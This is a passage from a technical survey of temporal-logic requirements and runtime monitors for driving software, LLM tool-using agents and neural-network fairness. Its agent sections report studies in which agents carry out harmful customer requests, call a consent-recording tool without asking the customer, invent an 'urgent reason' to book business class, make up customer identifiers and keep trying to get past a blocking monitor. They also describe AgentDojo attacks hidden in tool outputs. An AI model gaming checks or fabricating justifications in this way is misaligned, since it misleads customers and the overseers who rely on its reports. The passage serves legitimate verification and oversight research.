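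In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter. They wrote 19 driving rules, ranked them by priority, and compared the resulting judgements with people's choices of the better drive in each pair. One rule requires the car to stay on the correct side of the road. Applying it to the centre of the car instead of the whole car changed which drive ranked higher in 69 pairs and lowered agreement with people from 81.0% to 79.0%.

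Different language models also often translate the same traffic law into formulas with different meanings. Saha and colleagues had four models translate 108 Virginia driving laws, which average 273 words. All four formulas had the same meaning for only 25% of the laws, compared with 86.7% of the entries in an established benchmark whose requirements average nine words. Some of the disagreement is surely model error, so the low agreement rate makes the laws look more ambiguous than they are.

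### Recorded and simulated driving

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their formulas on more than 2,500 vehicles that drones had filmed on German motorways:

| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Obey speed limits | 77.92% |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 94.93% |
| Don't drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| Don't impede traffic | 99.79% |
| Don't stop | 100% |
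| Don't reverse or make a U-turn | 100% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of these | 36.56% |

The three perfect scores mean little, because nobody in the recordings stopped or turned round, and no situation called for an emergency lane. Drivers who closed in on a truck before overtaking probably account for many of the safe-distance violations. The required gap is a lenient 11 metres when both vehicles travel at 108 km/h, but it grows quickly when the one behind is faster. A car at 126 km/h behind a truck at 90 km/h needs 42 metres. The recordings also last only a few seconds each, so if a car cut in just before one began, the cut-in is missing from the data and the short gap counts as a violation.

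Driving software that was not designed to follow traffic rules can do far worse. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 planners, programs that choose a car's path, on 5,800 simulated scenes. It used a separate checking program for each of 34 traffic signs instead of temporal logic. A drive counted as a success only if the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination, because a car that gets stuck might never violate the sign.

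Ordinary planners succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. They had no explicit access to the rules, so this result is better evidence about the usual benchmarks, on which such planners score well, than about how hard the rules are to follow. Retraining one planner on drives that obeyed the rules, with the signs added to its inputs, raised its success rate from 5.9% to 72.3%.

### Any number of other vehicles

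The Lilo version of the cut-in rule has one signal for the gap, but the number of other vehicles on a real road changes over time. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore check the formula separately for every vehicle within sensor range. This works for a rule about the ego car and one other vehicle. Congestion requires counting vehicles, so they define congestion outside the temporal formula.

Chang and colleagues instead put quantifiers inside the formula, as in "always, for every vehicle ahead, the distance is above the threshold". The order of the quantifier and the temporal operator can change the meaning. "At every moment, some vehicle is within 5 metres behind" can be true of different vehicles at different moments, whereas "there is a vehicle that is within 5 metres behind at every moment" requires one vehicle to stay that close throughout. Expressing the second requires a language that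 can refer to the same vehicle at different times.

Quantifiers can make checking much slower. With 50 vehicles, a rule about every pair has 1,225 cases and a rule about every group of three has 19,600.

Other languages describe the scene as a graph. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle, 2025) represents vehicles, lanes and obstacles as nodes, and relations such as "is on" as links. A requirement is a smaller graph with conditions attached, for example that the ego car is in the oncoming lane and the oncoming vehicle is at least 30 metres away. The checker searches the scene for this pattern. This problem is NP-complete, and Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the checker's use while driving.

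The algorithm also assumes that the pattern fits the scene in only one place. If two vehicles are approaching, it could find the distant one, miss the near one, and report no problem.

The worst-case difficulty doesn't rule out practical use. *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* combines graphs with temporal logic and describes monitoring three leading systems from the CARLA driving challenge. *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025) also describes monitoring temporal properties and reports that its implementation is fast enough to use during a run.

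### Totals and averages

Under the cut-in rule, a drive that is 2 metres too close for one second has the same robustness as one that is 2 metres too close for an hour. Plain STL also has no operator for "at most ten seconds too close in total" or "an average gap of at least 30 metres". If a run has a fixed number of measurements, one could still write the ten-second rule as an enormous formula that lists every acceptable combination of moments. The average can't be written this way, because each comparison in plain STL uses the signals at a single moment.

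One solution is to compute a running total elsewhere and supply it as another signal, as with `monthsSinceLastLeave`, but a tool that tries to prove the requirement must then track one more changing quantity.

Researchers have also replaced the minimum in the robustness value with averages and sums. These variants distinguish a brief lapse from a long one, but an average can be positive despite a violation. For example, margins of −2 and 6 metres average to 2 metres, although the car was too close at the first moment.

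For lane keeping, lane centring and comfort, Chang and colleagues use sums over the whole drive instead of STL formulas. These sums can be used to rank two drives, but deciding whether either drive passes requires a threshold.

Planning a drive with high robustness takes a lot of computation, even with the standard definition. Halder and colleagues explain that the usual exact methods turn the minimums and maximums into many yes-or-no choices, and computing time can grow exponentially. Smooth approximations are easier to optimise, but they do not compute the exact robustness.

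### Signals that may be wrong

Evaluating an STL formula doesn't check whether its input signals are correct. If a distance requirement holds with a robustness of 3 metres, it still holds when the distance sensor is off by 2 metres, but that margin doesn't help if the software misses a vehicle or misclassifies it. In the 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, several sensors had detected the pedestrian. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, explain that the software never classified the pedestrian consistently, so it couldn't predict the pedestrian's path.

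Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) is designed for requirements on perception software. It has quantifiers over the detected objects in each video frame, and it can refer to an object's class, its position and the software's confidence in the class. One requirement written in STPL is that every new object receives a class within one second and then keeps it until the object disappears. In a sequence from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, a detector labelled one road user a cyclist and then, a frame later, a pedestrian. This change violates the requirement, and detecting the violation doesn't require knowing which label was right.

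Checking STPL formulas is PSPACE-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a smaller language that a program can check in polynomial time after the drive. STPL's quantifiers cover only detected objects, so if the software misses a pedestrian, no requirement about detected objects applies to that pedestrian unless someone adds the correct labels to the recording.

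The same gap affects the results of Dagda and colleagues. They trained a driving model with rewards for following the Highway Code, and the share of rule checks it passed on new simulator data rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. The best version never failed the check on giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. But that check relies on a separate vision-language model to detect from the camera image whether anyone is crossing or waiting to cross. If that model misses a pedestrian, the evaluator marks the rule as inactive and records no violation, even if the car drives straight on.

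## Rules about the order of an AI agent's tool calls

An AI agent that works for a shop or an airline acts through tool calls, and many of its rules concern the order of those calls. In τ-bench, a widely used test for such agents, a language model plays a customer who wants to return an item or change a flight, and the agent has to help while following a written policy. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer, by email address or by name and zip code, before it does anything else. A tool call arrives as structured data, so a checker can tell exactly when the agent reads an order, whereas a checker for a self-driving car depends on perception software that might miss a pedestrian.

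### One rule in two languages

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, a rule language together with a program that enforces the rules while the agent runs. Slightly simplified, their identification rule looks like this:

```
before(
  get_order_details(order_id=o), True,
  f:find_user_id_by_email(email=.*),
  state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f) &&
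  output(f) != "Error: user not found"
)
```

The rule restricts `get_order_details`, and `True` means that the rule applies to every call to this tool. Before the agent reads an order, it must have successfully looked up a customer by email, and the order must belong to that customer. `output` refers to the result of an earlier call, and `state` refers to the shop's database.

Customers may also identify themselves by name and zip code, so the full rule needs a second copy for that lookup, joined to the first by "or". The combined rule is slightly too strict because each copy covers every order the agent reads. Either email lookups must justify all the orders, or name lookups must justify all of them. If Ann gives her email and Bob gives his name, and the agent reads one order for each, the run breaks the combined rule although the agent did nothing wrong. This is harmless in τ-bench because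 each conversation has only one customer.

The LTLf version has the same form as the approval rule for refunds:

```
((not readOrder) until identified) or (always not readOrder)
```

This formula doesn't capture the link between the order and the customer. Once Ann has identified herself, the agent may read Bob's orders too. Fixing this requires a separate formula for each order, as with several refund claims in one log. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates this for agents that book travel and do similar office work. Its formulas contain placeholders, such as an origin and a destination, which the program fills in as the values come up, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

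### A violating call, step by step

In one τ-bench task, a customer named Aarav Anderson wants to exchange two tea kettles from order #W4316152. Kamath and colleagues gave this task to Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025. Its first tool call was `get_order_details`, with no identification. Agent-C handles such a call as follows:

1. It reads the tool's name and arguments and looks up the order's owner in the database.
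2. It adds the call to the trace of tool calls so far. The trace is empty, so this call happens at time 0.
3. It translates the rule into first-order logic: for every time t, if the agent reads an order at t, then at some earlier time a lookup found the order's owner.
4. It asks an SMT solver whether any continuation of the trace satisfies this formula. No time is earlier than 0, and nothing the agent does later can change that, so the answer is `unsat`.
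5. It discards the call and has the model write another.

The model then looked up the customer by name and zip code, read the order and completed the exchange.

In this query, `sat` means the call may go ahead, whereas in the refund-cap query it meant a violation. Agent-C can't require that every continuation satisfy the rule, because an agent could always misbehave later, so the check would block nearly every call. If the solver reaches its two-minute limit without an answer, Agent-C discards the call.

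### Numbers and data in temporal logic

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe ContrAgent, a system from September 2026 that keeps LTLf but puts numbers and data into the atomic predicates:

| Predicate | True when … |
|---|---|
| `Call(refund)` | the agent calls the refund tool |
| `Num(refund, amount) ≤ 42` | the refund's amount is at most 42 |
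| `Cnt(transfer) ≤ 2` | the agent has made at most two transfers so far |
| `Match(account, customer)` | the call's account equals the stored value `customer` |
| `OutHas(lookup, found)` | the result of the lookup contains "found" |

The monitor keeps a counter for each running quantity and stores context values, such as the caller's identity. At every event, it updates these and checks whether each predicate is true. The temporal formula uses only these truth values. One example contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to 42 dollars. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of 50 dollars, ContrAgent blocks the call because the amount predicate is false, even though the order is right.

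A formula with finitely many true-or-false predicates can be compiled into a finite automaton, a state machine that reads one event at a time. For the LTLf identification rule it has three states:

| Current state | Agent reads an order | A lookup succeeds | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | broken | identified | waiting |
| identified | identified | identified | identified |
| broken | broken | broken | broken |

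The monitor needs to store only the current state, however long the run gets. The counters stay outside the automaton because it would otherwise need a separate state for every possible count.

Automata can still be enormous. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) cites a doubly exponential worst-case size for one common kind. ContrAgent therefore doesn't build the whole automaton. It keeps the part of the formula that the run has yet to satisfy and rewrites it after each event. On one benchmark this added 0.16 milliseconds per call.

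ContrAgent's counters can track values that Cedar leaves to the application, such as a running total of refunds. But the guarantee depends on the agent's software reporting every event faithfully, which Xiao and colleagues assume it does.

### Verdicts on an unfinished run

While a run is still going, a formula can have one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| permanently true | every continuation satisfies it | the identification rule, after a successful lookup |
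| permanently false | every continuation violates it | the identification rule, after the agent reads an order too early |
| true so far | it would hold if the run stopped now, but could still fail | the identification rule, before any lookup or order |
| false so far | it would fail if the run stopped now, but could still hold | "a confirmation follows each refund", with one confirmation outstanding |

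A contract in ContrAgent has two formulas, an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid refund limits, and the guarantee that the agent stays within them. If the assumption becomes permanently false, the contract's status is IDLE, and the agent isn't to blame. If the guarantee becomes permanently false while the assumption could still hold, the status is FAIL. Otherwise it is ACTIVE, even if a required confirmation hasn't happened yet. When the session ends, the "so far" verdicts become final, and a contract still missing that confirmation changes from ACTIVE to FAIL.

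ContrAgent checks each contract separately, so it can let an agent reach a dead end, where the agent can no longer satisfy all the contracts together. Suppose one contract requires a message to the supervisor sometime after each refund, and another forbids messages once the case is closed. If the agent pays a refund and closes the case without sending a message, it can still satisfy either contract, but not both. Agent-C would block the agent from closing the case, because it puts all the rules into one query. MENTOR finds dead ends in advance by treating the run as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment chooses their results.

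### Why a monitor can't force an action

A monitor can stop an agent from reading an order too early by refusing the call, but it can't prevent a missing confirmation this way because there is no call to refuse. The requirement to send a confirmation stays "false so far" until the session ends, when the agent can no longer send one.

The ContrAgent monitor reminds the agent of outstanding duties at the end of a session. If a rule requires a confirmation immediately after a refund, ContrAgent blocks every other action until the agent confirms, but the agent can still stop without confirming.

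MENTOR also blocks the agent's final `done` call while a duty is open, and suggests a call that would make progress. With open models, it can make the model more likely to write that call. Even this doesn't guarantee success, because the outcome may depend on things the agent can't control. For example, one of MENTOR's travel rules requires a confirmed booking, so if every train and flight is full, the agent can never properly finish.

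If a required call is missing, Agent-C still lets the session end but marks it as an error. Its proof of compliance covers only sessions that end without this mark.

Checking an agent's whole plan before it starts can catch some violations early. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, a system that turns the plan into a state machine and checks temporal rules on it. Such a checker can reject a plan that lacks a required confirmation, but the agent may later depart from the plan.

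### What rival languages can express

A rule in *AgentSpec* (2025) consists of a triggering event, some test functions and a response, such as stopping the action. The tests are ordinary code, so they can check almost anything in the current state and the proposed action. They can check the order of events only if the state records it.

FORGE, the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), uses Datalog, a language of if-then rules that derive new facts from recorded ones. An action goes ahead if the rules derive "allow" and don't derive "deny". Datalog is decidable, so FORGE always reaches a verdict. Xiao and colleagues point out that FORGE's rules can require something to have happened before an action but can't require a follow-up after it.

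| Requirement | FORGE | ContrAgent | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approval comes before each refund | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent sends a confirmation after each refund | no | yes | yes |
| The confirmation also has to succeed | no | yes | no |
| The agent closes every file it opens, however many there are | no | only with a separate formula for each file | yes |

Agent-C can't require the confirmation to succeed because its rules may refer only to the results of past calls. It handles any number of files because its rules can quantify over the data in calls. It can also query the shop's database, whereas Xiao and colleagues left out one benchmark's rules that depend on database facts.

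Some languages, such as metric first-order temporal logic, combine temporal operators, quantifiers over data and time limits. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies this logic to recorded agent runs.

### Counting and matching

LTL can express "at most two transfers" by nesting its operators, though the formula grows with the limit. It can't express "there are never more refunds than approvals", because every LTL formula on finite traces has an equivalent finite automaton, and no finite automaton can check this rule.

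If an automaton with ten states reads eleven runs that begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 approvals, at least two of the runs must leave it in the same state after the approvals. Suppose these are the runs with 3 and 7 approvals. The automaton will then treat any refunds that follow in the same way for both runs. Five refunds are acceptable after 7 approvals but not after 3, so it gets one of the two runs wrong. The same argument works for any finite number of states.

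The rule `always (balance ≥ 0)` requires that refunds never outnumber approvals, where `balance` is a counter that goes up with each approval and down with each refund. ContrAgent's published predicates compare each count with a fixed number, so someone would have to add `balance` as a new quantity.

Matching each refund to an approval for the same order is harder than counting approvals and refunds. If all orders share one balance of unused approvals, an approval for Ann's order could permit Bob's refund, so each order needs its own balance. Agent-C can require an earlier approval with the same order number, but its `before` rule lets one approval permit any number of refunds for that order.

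Counters add little work for a monitor, because it only has to update them for the run it is observing. Proving something about every possible run of a system with counters is much harder, and with two counters the problem can be undecidable, as Schilling and Zimmermann proved.

### Testing requirements that have no deadline

Developers also use LTL formulas as goals in training. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines when a learning program can be guaranteed, with high probability, to find behaviour close to the best possible after finitely many steps of practice in an unknown environment. It proves that this guarantee is possible only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. "The light is on for the first two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach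 the goal" doesn't.

Their explanation uses two environments, each with two buttons that an agent can press. In the first, each press of the left button leads to the goal with a small probability p, each press of the right button leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. In the second, the buttons are swapped. Always pressing the correct button reaches the goal with probability 1, but the agent has to find out which button that is.

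In N presses, the chance of seeing anything happen is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, the agent has about a 0.1% chance of seeing anything in 1,000 presses, and if it sees nothing, it can only guess. No fixed number of presses is enough in general, because for any N, p can be so small that the agent will probably see nothing. "Never enter the trap" has the same problem, so the limit applies to safety properties as well as liveness properties.

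The theorem is about learning, but its argument also applies to testing. If an agent hasn't replied for 1,000 steps, a tester can't tell whether it will never reply or has a one-in-a-million chance of replying at each step. Similarly, a tester who sees no leak in 1,000 steps can't conclude that the agent never leaks.

A deadline makes testing feasible because each test of a requirement such as "a reply comes within ten steps" has a definite result. If 300 independent tests all pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs fail, assuming the tests resemble real use. If all sessions have a maximum length, every requirement on a session has a deadline, though long sessions may take very many tests to cover.

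### How well the monitors worked

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy. Utility is the share in which it followed the policy and also completed the task. The models date from 2025, with GPT-5 from August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September:

| Model and tasks | Conformance, alone | Conformance, with Agent-C | Utility, alone | Utility, with Agent-C |
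|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

In another 34 tasks, the customer tries to get the agent to break the policy, for example by cancelling someone else's order. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in only 4 of the 17 retail tasks of this kind and carried out the harmful request in 5. With Agent-C, no model carried out any of the harmful requests. The paper's headline figure of 77.4% conformance for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C is an average over all 199 tasks.

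Xiao and colleagues evaluated ContrAgent on four benchmarks. SOPBench, the only one with live agents, covers seven kinds of customer service. Some tasks are permitted and the agent should complete them, while others are forbidden. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, also from 2025:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
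| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, putting the rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. On recorded runs from 23 models, ContrAgent caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute nearly all the misses to rules that their library lacked.

The other three benchmarks also use recorded runs:

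- **AgentDojo** hides an attacker's instructions in text that tools return. ContrAgent cut the attacks' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3% across 22 models. Most of the attacks it missed involved no malicious tool call.
- **R-Judge** contains 571 records that people labelled safe or unsafe. ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of its alarms were right.
- **τ²-bench**, a successor to τ-bench, scores only the final result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, got the right result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. On no task did it also follow every rule in all four.

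In 97% to 99% of its successful τ²-bench runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which makes the overall result sound worse than it is. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four successful runs that followed every other rule is 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

### Full conformance means conformance to the written rules

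Agent-C's design almost guarantees its 100% result, since Kamath and colleagues prove that it never allows a call that breaks the formal rules. The proof does not cover whether those rules capture the policy.

The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Kamath and colleagues' formal rule accepts the original method or any method whose name contains "gift_card". A refund to a stranger's gift card would therefore satisfy the rule, though the refund tool itself might reject it.

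The policy also requires the customer's explicit consent before some changes. Agent-C can check tool calls but not the conversation, so the researchers added a tool, `action_confirmed`, that the agent calls to record the customer's consent. An agent can therefore pass the check by calling this tool without asking the customer. Anand and colleagues similarly found that agents in their travel tasks often invented an "urgent reason" to justify booking business class.

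Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the formal rules. With these rules, Qwen3-8B reached the same conformance and utility on the ordinary retail tasks as with the handwritten ones. But the handwritten rule on access to personal details requires them to belong to the customer the agent has identified, while the generated clause for email lookups, as printed, accepts any customer once a lookup has succeeded. Ordinary tasks would rarely expose this gap, because honest customers don't ask for other people's details.

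### Translation accuracy and safe completion

Dantas and colleagues report that 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were correct. The lower figure is for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the upper one is for the best model that researchers had trained specially for the task. GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time, so a syntax check would have missed most of the errors. PDDL isn't a temporal logic, so these figures are only weak evidence about translation into LTL. For LTL, the survey reports valid syntax in over 90% of cases, but found no study with an error rate in meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks.

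To catch such errors, MENTOR has one language model write the formulas and another write example runs, labeling each as compliant or not. A program compares the formulas' results with the labels, and the models revise their work until the two match. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't prove the formulas right.

The survey also warns that agents may do little useful work when their unsafe actions are blocked. In a τ-bench study with two small open models, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents made up customer identifiers and kept trying to get past the check. Agent-C raised utility on the same benchmark, perhaps because it has the model replace a bad tool call immediately, but the two studies used different models and monitors.

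Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of seven of their nine main claims "Very Low", the lowest of four ratings, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The seven include the PDDL accuracy range, the low rate of safe completion, and the 100% conformance reported for Agent-C and AgentSpec. Each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

### "The agent does not mislead the customer"

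This requirement is easy to write in LTLf:

```
always not misleading
```

The difficulty is in the atomic predicate. ContrAgent can test whether a message matches a text pattern, which would catch a banned phrase such as "guaranteed refund" but would miss a misleading statement worded differently. Xiao and colleagues say that harms of this kind need a separate content check.

A language model can supply the missing judgement. MENTOR already uses one to turn customers' requests and tools' replies into formal events. The automaton processes the model's verdicts correctly, but a wrong verdict can still lead to a wrong result. Small error rates add up when a rule must hold for every message. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of honest messages, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one message in about 40% of honest 50-message conversations.

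The requirement that an agent not send misleading messages can partly be written as a rule about order. For example, "Your refund has been paid" is misleading if no refund has gone through, so a rule can forbid the agent from sending that message until the refund tool returns success. Detecting the message however it is worded may still require a language model, but that is easier than judging whether a message is misleading.

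Omissions are harder to catch with rules about the order of tool calls. An agent can tell a customer how to return a laptop without mentioning the restocking fee. Every tool call is in order and every statement is true, so a person or a model has to judge whether the agent should have mentioned the fee.

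## Requirements that compare two runs of a system

Monitors for tool calls check one run at a time, but some requirements can't be checked that way. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans, and if two applicants differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, the network must give both the same decision. If it refuses Ann a loan, her run alone doesn't show whether it would have approved an otherwise identical man.

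### Why no test of single decisions is enough

A test of single decisions is a list of acceptable combinations of an application and a decision. A model passes if all its decisions are on the list. Suppose some list passed exactly the models that treat applicants equally:

- A model that approves everyone treats applicants equally, so "approve" must be acceptable for every application.
- A model that refuses everyone also treats them equally, so "refuse" must be acceptable for every application.
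- The list therefore accepts every decision on every application, so it passes a model that approves all men and refuses all women.

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" in 2008 for requirements like this. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented by its set of traces, whereas a trace property is a set of acceptable traces. Equal treatment is the set of all systems that contain no unequal pair.

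Clarkson and Schneider also generalised safety properties to hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a k-safety property if every violation can be proved from the finite beginnings of at most k runs, whatever steps or runs are added. An ordinary safety property is a 1-safety property. Equal treatment is a 2-safety property, because two decisions are enough to prove a violation. "Men and women get loans at the same rate" is not a k-safety property for any k, because decisions on more applicants could always even out the rates.

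### Two copies side by side

A 2-safety property of a system is an ordinary safety property of a larger system made of two copies of the original. Building this larger system is called self-composition. Each run of the larger system is a pair of runs of the original, so a tool that checks single runs can compare the two.

VNN-LIB 2.0 supports this directly. Let the loan network take the protected attribute (0 or 1), income and debt, with income and debt scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It returns one score, and the bank approves the loan if the score is at least 0. After the version line, the query is:

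```
(declare-network loan
  (declare-input X real [3])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network loan2
  (equal-to loan)
  (declare-input V real [3])
  (declare-output W real [1]))

(assert (or (== X[0] 0.0) (== X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (== V[0] (- 1.0 X[0])))
(assert (and (== V[1] X[1]) (== V[2] X[2])))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)
             (>= X[2] 0.0) (<= X[2] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= Y[0] 0.0) (< W[0] 0.0)))
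```

The second and third assertions give the two applicants opposite attributes and identical finances. The last one restricts the search to pairs in which the network approves the first applicant and refuses the second. As before, `unsat` means that the requirement holds. Roy and colleagues define `equal-to` strictly, so both declarations must use the same network file, even if another file computes the same function.

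A bank can satisfy this requirement by leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, call the criterion overly simplistic for this reason. The network could still treat groups differently through an input closely related to the attribute, such as a postcode.

Monotonicity is another 2-safety property. Regulators require it in credit scoring and insurance pricing, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. For the loan network, more debt must not raise the approval score. The query keeps the two copies and replaces the assertions about the second applicant and the scores:

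```
(assert (and (== V[0] X[0]) (== V[1] X[1])))
(assert (and (>= V[2] X[2]) (<= V[2] 1.0)))
(assert (> W[0] Y[0]))
```

The first line is easy to forget. Boetius and Leue's printed definition of monotonicity omits it, so the definition orders the two values of the chosen input but doesn't require the other inputs to be equal. Two applicants with equal debts and different incomes would then need equal scores, because each has at least as much debt as the other, and only a network that ignores everything except debt could satisfy the definition.

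Their broader idea is to build the comparison into the network. One small added network generates the pairs of inputs, for example by taking the minimum and maximum of two debts to put them in the right order. Another turns the outputs into a single number that is negative exactly when the pair violates the requirement. The solver then only has to check whether that number can be negative, which suits tools that accept only a box of inputs and a bound on the output.

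*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) gives theoretical support for using existing solvers. It proves that checking monotonicity is exactly as hard, in the worst case, as checking that a network's output stays within given limits, because a constant number of extra nodes turns one problem into the other. The same is true of checking equal treatment. In practice, the second copy of the network still adds computation, since a network with 50 ReLU nodes becomes one with 100.

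### Global robustness and the decision boundary

Local robustness covers the inputs close to one chosen input, such as a labelled photo, while global robustness is meant to cover every input. The naive version of global robustness requires the system to make the same decision for any two inputs that differ by at most ε.

No useful model can meet the requirement that two applications get the same decision whenever their incomes and debts differ by less than ε. If an approved application and a refused one have the same protected attribute, the income and debt of the first can be changed into those of the second in steps smaller than ε. The decision must change from "approve" to "refuse" at one of these steps, and the applications just before and after that step violate the requirement. Only models whose decisions never depend on income or debt can meet it. Equal treatment doesn't have this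 problem, because the protected attribute can't be changed from one value to the other in small steps.

Boetius and Leue describe two repairs. One limits how much the network's scores may change between neighbouring inputs, without constraining the decision. The other lets the network give an extra answer, "not robust here", near a decision boundary.

A third repair uses the network's confidence. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require two neighbouring inputs to get the same decision only if the network's confidence in one of them is above a threshold κ. Confidence here is the largest output of softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two classes, it depends only on the winning class's lead d:

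```
confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))
```

A lead of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, and a lead of 1.1 gives about 0.75. Confidence is close to 0.5 at the boundary, so the requirement doesn't apply there when κ = 0.75. The network still violates the requirement if it approves an application with a confidence of 0.8 and refuses another within ε of it.

A network with low confidence on every input passes the repaired requirement automatically. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 lowers its confidence without changing any of its decisions. For example, a lead of 3 becomes 0.03, and the confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.51. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this problem and point to separate research on making confidence match accuracy. Anyone who relies on such a proof should also check how well the two match.

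### Experiments with small networks

Athavale and colleagues trained four networks of up to 50 nodes on public data and checked them with Marabou on a single processor. German Credit concerns loan applicants, and COMPAS concerns the risk that a defendant will reoffend:

| Network | Requirement | Confidence above | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | fairness by gender | 0.5 | proved | 10 seconds |
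| German Credit | fairness by age | 0.5 | proved | 11 seconds |
| COMPAS | fairness by gender | 0.5 | violated | 7 seconds |
| COMPAS | fairness by ethnicity | 0.5 | violated | 18 seconds |
| COMPAS | fairness by ethnicity | 0.99 | violated | 26 seconds |
| COMPAS | fairness by ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 minutes |

For global robustness, a search over thresholds took 45 seconds and found that the German Credit network is robust at confidences above 0.75.

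The Adult network, which predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, was robust at all confidences above 0.5. With two classes the confidence is never below 0.5, so this is almost the naive requirement, which a network can meet only if its decisions hardly depend on the numeric inputs. The network was right 77% of the time, and about 76% of the people in the data earn 50,000 dollars or less, so it may be robust only because it gives nearly everyone the same answer.

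Softmax contains exponentials, which Marabou can't handle, so the method approximates it with 35 straight segments. With two classes the error is tiny. With three, as in the COMPAS network, the approximate confidence can be about 0.17 too low. Running the COMPAS network on the ethnicity counterexample gave a real confidence of 0.969, so the network is unfair at thresholds below 0.969. It is fair above 0.999, and the range between is undecided. With ten classes the error can reach 0.5, and because the soundness proof also needs an approximate confidence above 0.5, the method could certify nothing.

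Later work tries to make the problem easier. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) applies the same confidence-based definitions to networks made of logic gates, which a solver for purely true-or-false formulas can check. *SMiLE* (2025) enforces the requirement during training instead of checking it afterwards. The main part of the network it trains for monotonicity has 160 ReLU nodes. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) checks global robustness by splitting the problem into cases, as the best solvers do for single networks.

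### Comparing runs that unfold over time

HyperLTL extends LTL to several runs. A formula begins with quantifiers over runs ("for all runs" or "there is a run"), followed by an LTL formula in which each atomic predicate is labeled with the run it refers to.

Suppose the shop's staff add private notes about suspected fraud to customers' files, and the refund agent must not reveal them. This is a case of noninterference, a classic security requirement that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs:

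```
for all runs s, for all runs t:
  if   always (asked[s] = asked[t])
  then always (reply[s] = reply[t])
```

If the customer writes the same messages in both runs, the agent must give the same replies, whatever the notes contain. HyperLTL has only true-or-false predicates, so each equation is shorthand for comparing all the facts that encode a message.

Two unfinished conversations can never violate this formula, because the customers' messages might still differ later, which would make the "if" part false. They probably will differ, since customers respond to what the agent tells them. A monitor needs a stricter formula, in which `sameAsked` and `sameReply` stand for the two equations:

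```
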